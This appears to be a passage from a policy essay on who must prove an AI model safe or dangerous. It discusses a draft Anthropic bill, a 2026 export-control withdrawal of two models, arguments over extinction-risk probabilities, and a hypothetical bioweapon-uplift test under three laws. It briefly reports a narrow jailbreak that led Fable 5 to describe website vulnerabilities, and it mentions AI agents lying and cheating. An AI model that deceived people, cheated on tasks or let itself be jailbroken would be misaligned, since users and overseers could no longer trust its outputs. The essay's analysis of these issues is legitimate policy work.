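The judge would also have to consider how much a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft never requires the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. His objection is a little too strong, because the government must already show a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. But once it has, the only harm the judge would be explicitly required to weigh is the harm from blocking the model.

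Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and finds it inadequate. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the section on overriding state laws.

The Constitution might require an approval law to be somewhat closer to Anthropic's design. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that a state that licensed films had to decide quickly, go to court if it wanted to ban one, and bear the burden of proof there. If judges treated an AI model as speech, an approval law might need similar protections. Congress would then have less freedom to make companies prove that their models are safe.

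### Two models withdrawn in June

Anthropic had a recent reason to want a judge involved. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick notified the company that its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos, were subject to export controls. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, in theory including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off everyone's access to be sure of complying.

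The public learned of this from Anthropic, not from the government. The Cato Institute, which criticized the decision, reports that the decision followed evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found that Fable 5 could describe security weaknesses in websites they pointed it at. The jailbreak was apparently narrow and did not defeat the model's safeguards in general. Katie Moussouris, who runs a cybersecurity firm, said this kind of information is much more useful to people defending websites than to attackers.

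Officials may have had better evidence that they could not publish, but outsiders had no way to tell. The government did not explain why it restricted only Anthropic when other companies' models also had advanced hacking abilities. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules that make agencies take public comments and defend their reasons in court, so even the lenient court review that the EPA faced over leaded gasoline was largely unavailable.

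Anthropic said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Both models returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that this episode and others have created a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that June disclaimed any licensing requirement. Schiff's bill would at least put such a system into statute. But under Anthropic's own draft, the evidence disclosed in June would almost certainly not have been enough for the government to act, because a list of website weaknesses doesn't show an imminent risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

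### Can policy use the probabilities?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can predict car accidents from millions of past cases, and astronomers can predict an asteroid's path from a good theory of how it moves. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no past cases or comparable theory, so they have only their own judgment.

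Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good record on ordinary questions would help, because it is little evidence of how well someone estimates very small risks. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.1% chance, and none of the disasters happens. The chance of that was 37% if the first forecaster was right and 90% if the second was. A legislator who began with equal trust in both should now be only 71% confident in the second.

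They add that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. They prefer policies that make sense whatever the true risk, such as better defenses against cyberattacks.

The most serious problem with this argument is that doing nothing also depends on a probability. Under the formula that compares the two possible mistakes, a government that leaves a model alone is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below some threshold, even if it refuses to estimate that chance. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that measures useful at every probability avoid this problem. That answer works for cyber defense, but it doesn't settle whether a regulator should allow a particular model on the market.

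Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author is much more worried about AI, is still somewhat sympathetic to the argument. The author compares science to a court that excludes even informative rumors, as the judge in Musk's lawsuit excluded other people's extinction estimates. Such rules protect against bias, and loosening them might lead to bans on vaccines sooner than to sensible AI laws. But they are slow, and Svante Arrhenius estimated how much the planet would warm from carbon dioxide in 1896, about 80 years before scientists broadly agreed.

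The author fears that AI will not allow that much time. Researchers at the evaluation group METR tried to repeat an experiment on whether AI speeds up programmers, but participants dropped out or changed their tasks because they didn't want to work without AI. Still, the author hopes that scientists can agree enough to support serious technical standards, partly because they already have thousands of examples of AI agents lying and cheating to study.

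### Who should produce the evidence?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that policy should rest on evidence but objects to requiring proof of harm before regulating at all. AI companies control access to their models, pay for much of the research and choose what to publish. Familiar harms are also easier to measure than unprecedented ones. Requiring proof first therefore rewards companies for not looking for harm, as tobacco and oil companies learned. Breast implant manufacturers benefited similarly from almost 30 years without good studies.

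They conclude that AI law should first produce evidence, and they list 15 ways to do it. The law could require companies to register their models, allow outside testing, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Some American bills follow this approach. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators ask companies how much of their AI research is done by AI without human review. People can think the government should have this information without believing that a catastrophe is coming.

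A skeptic could reply that more evidence may not settle the disagreement. In Rosenberg's study, the researchers expected the answer to even one of the most informative questions they could find to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two groups. A law that only requires evidence to be collected could then become another way to delay, with new reports each year and no decision. Companies may also avoid running tests if they would have to publish bad results, so a duty to report works poorly without a duty to test.

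Casper and his colleagues answer the first point well, because regulators don't need everyone to agree about extinction. They need to know narrower things, such as whether a particular model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. But a law that produces this evidence must still specify what happens when experts disagree about it.

The two sides are closer on policy than their papers' titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor have also called reducing uncertainty a goal of AI policy, and they support reporting and transparency rules. They disagree with many worried researchers about whether the government should restrict a model before evidence has reduced that uncertainty.

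### One disputed test under three laws

Suppose a company wants to release a model, and an outside evaluator tests whether it would help untrained people plan a biological attack. Forty volunteers try to write a workable laboratory plan for a harmless substitute. Six of the 20 who use the model succeed, compared with three of the 20 who have only the internet. If the model made no difference, its users would still lead by at least this much about 23% of the time by chance.

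Ten qualified experts read the results. Five conclude that the model is dangerous because it seems to double the success rate. The other five think the test was too small and that writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out in a laboratory. The decision-maker finds both groups equally convincing.

| Law | What somebody must show | Result of the even split |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | The company must show that the model is acceptably safe | The company may not release it |
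| Government burden in court | The government must show an imminent catastrophic risk | The company may release it |
| Duty to disclose | The company must publish the test and its safety plans | The company may release it, and the public can read the results |

The experts who are worried about harm win under the first law, as they would have in a dispute over a new food additive. They lose under the second, and under the third nobody has to decide which experts are right. If an agency could block the model itself and a court reviewed its decision deferentially, the agency could side with either group, as the EPA could with leaded gasoline.

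The government's position in court depends heavily on what "imminent catastrophic risk" means. If the government had to show that an attack would probably happen soon, it could lose even if all ten experts agreed about the model's abilities, because none of them knows what terrorists are planning. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the phrase covers a "present or impending" risk that is foreseeable and material. A judge could read that as requiring only a real chance of disaster, much as Judge Wright read "endanger". Even some experts who doubt that an attack is likely might then support the government's case.

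The laws also affect whether anyone runs a better test. If ten times as many volunteers took part and the success rates stayed the same, 60 of 200 would succeed with the model and 30 of 200 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand trials, so the larger test would answer the complaint about size, though not the one about laboratory skills. Under an approval law, a company that believes its model is safe has good reason to pay for the larger test, because an inconclusive one keeps the model off the market. If the government has the burden of proof, an inconclusive test benefits the company, and officials would need both money and access to the model to run another. A disclosure law requires nobody to run the larger test unless it also specifies how large a test must be.

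The approval law has this advantage, but if the second group of experts is right, it makes patients and researchers wait for a useful model while the company gathers more data. Experts may object to the next model as well. Disclosure is much less burdensome, and it may work well if the company runs the model on its own computers, since the company can add safeguards or withdraw the model when new evidence appears. It works badly if the company lets anyone download the model, because the company can't recall the copies if a larger test later proves the worried experts right.
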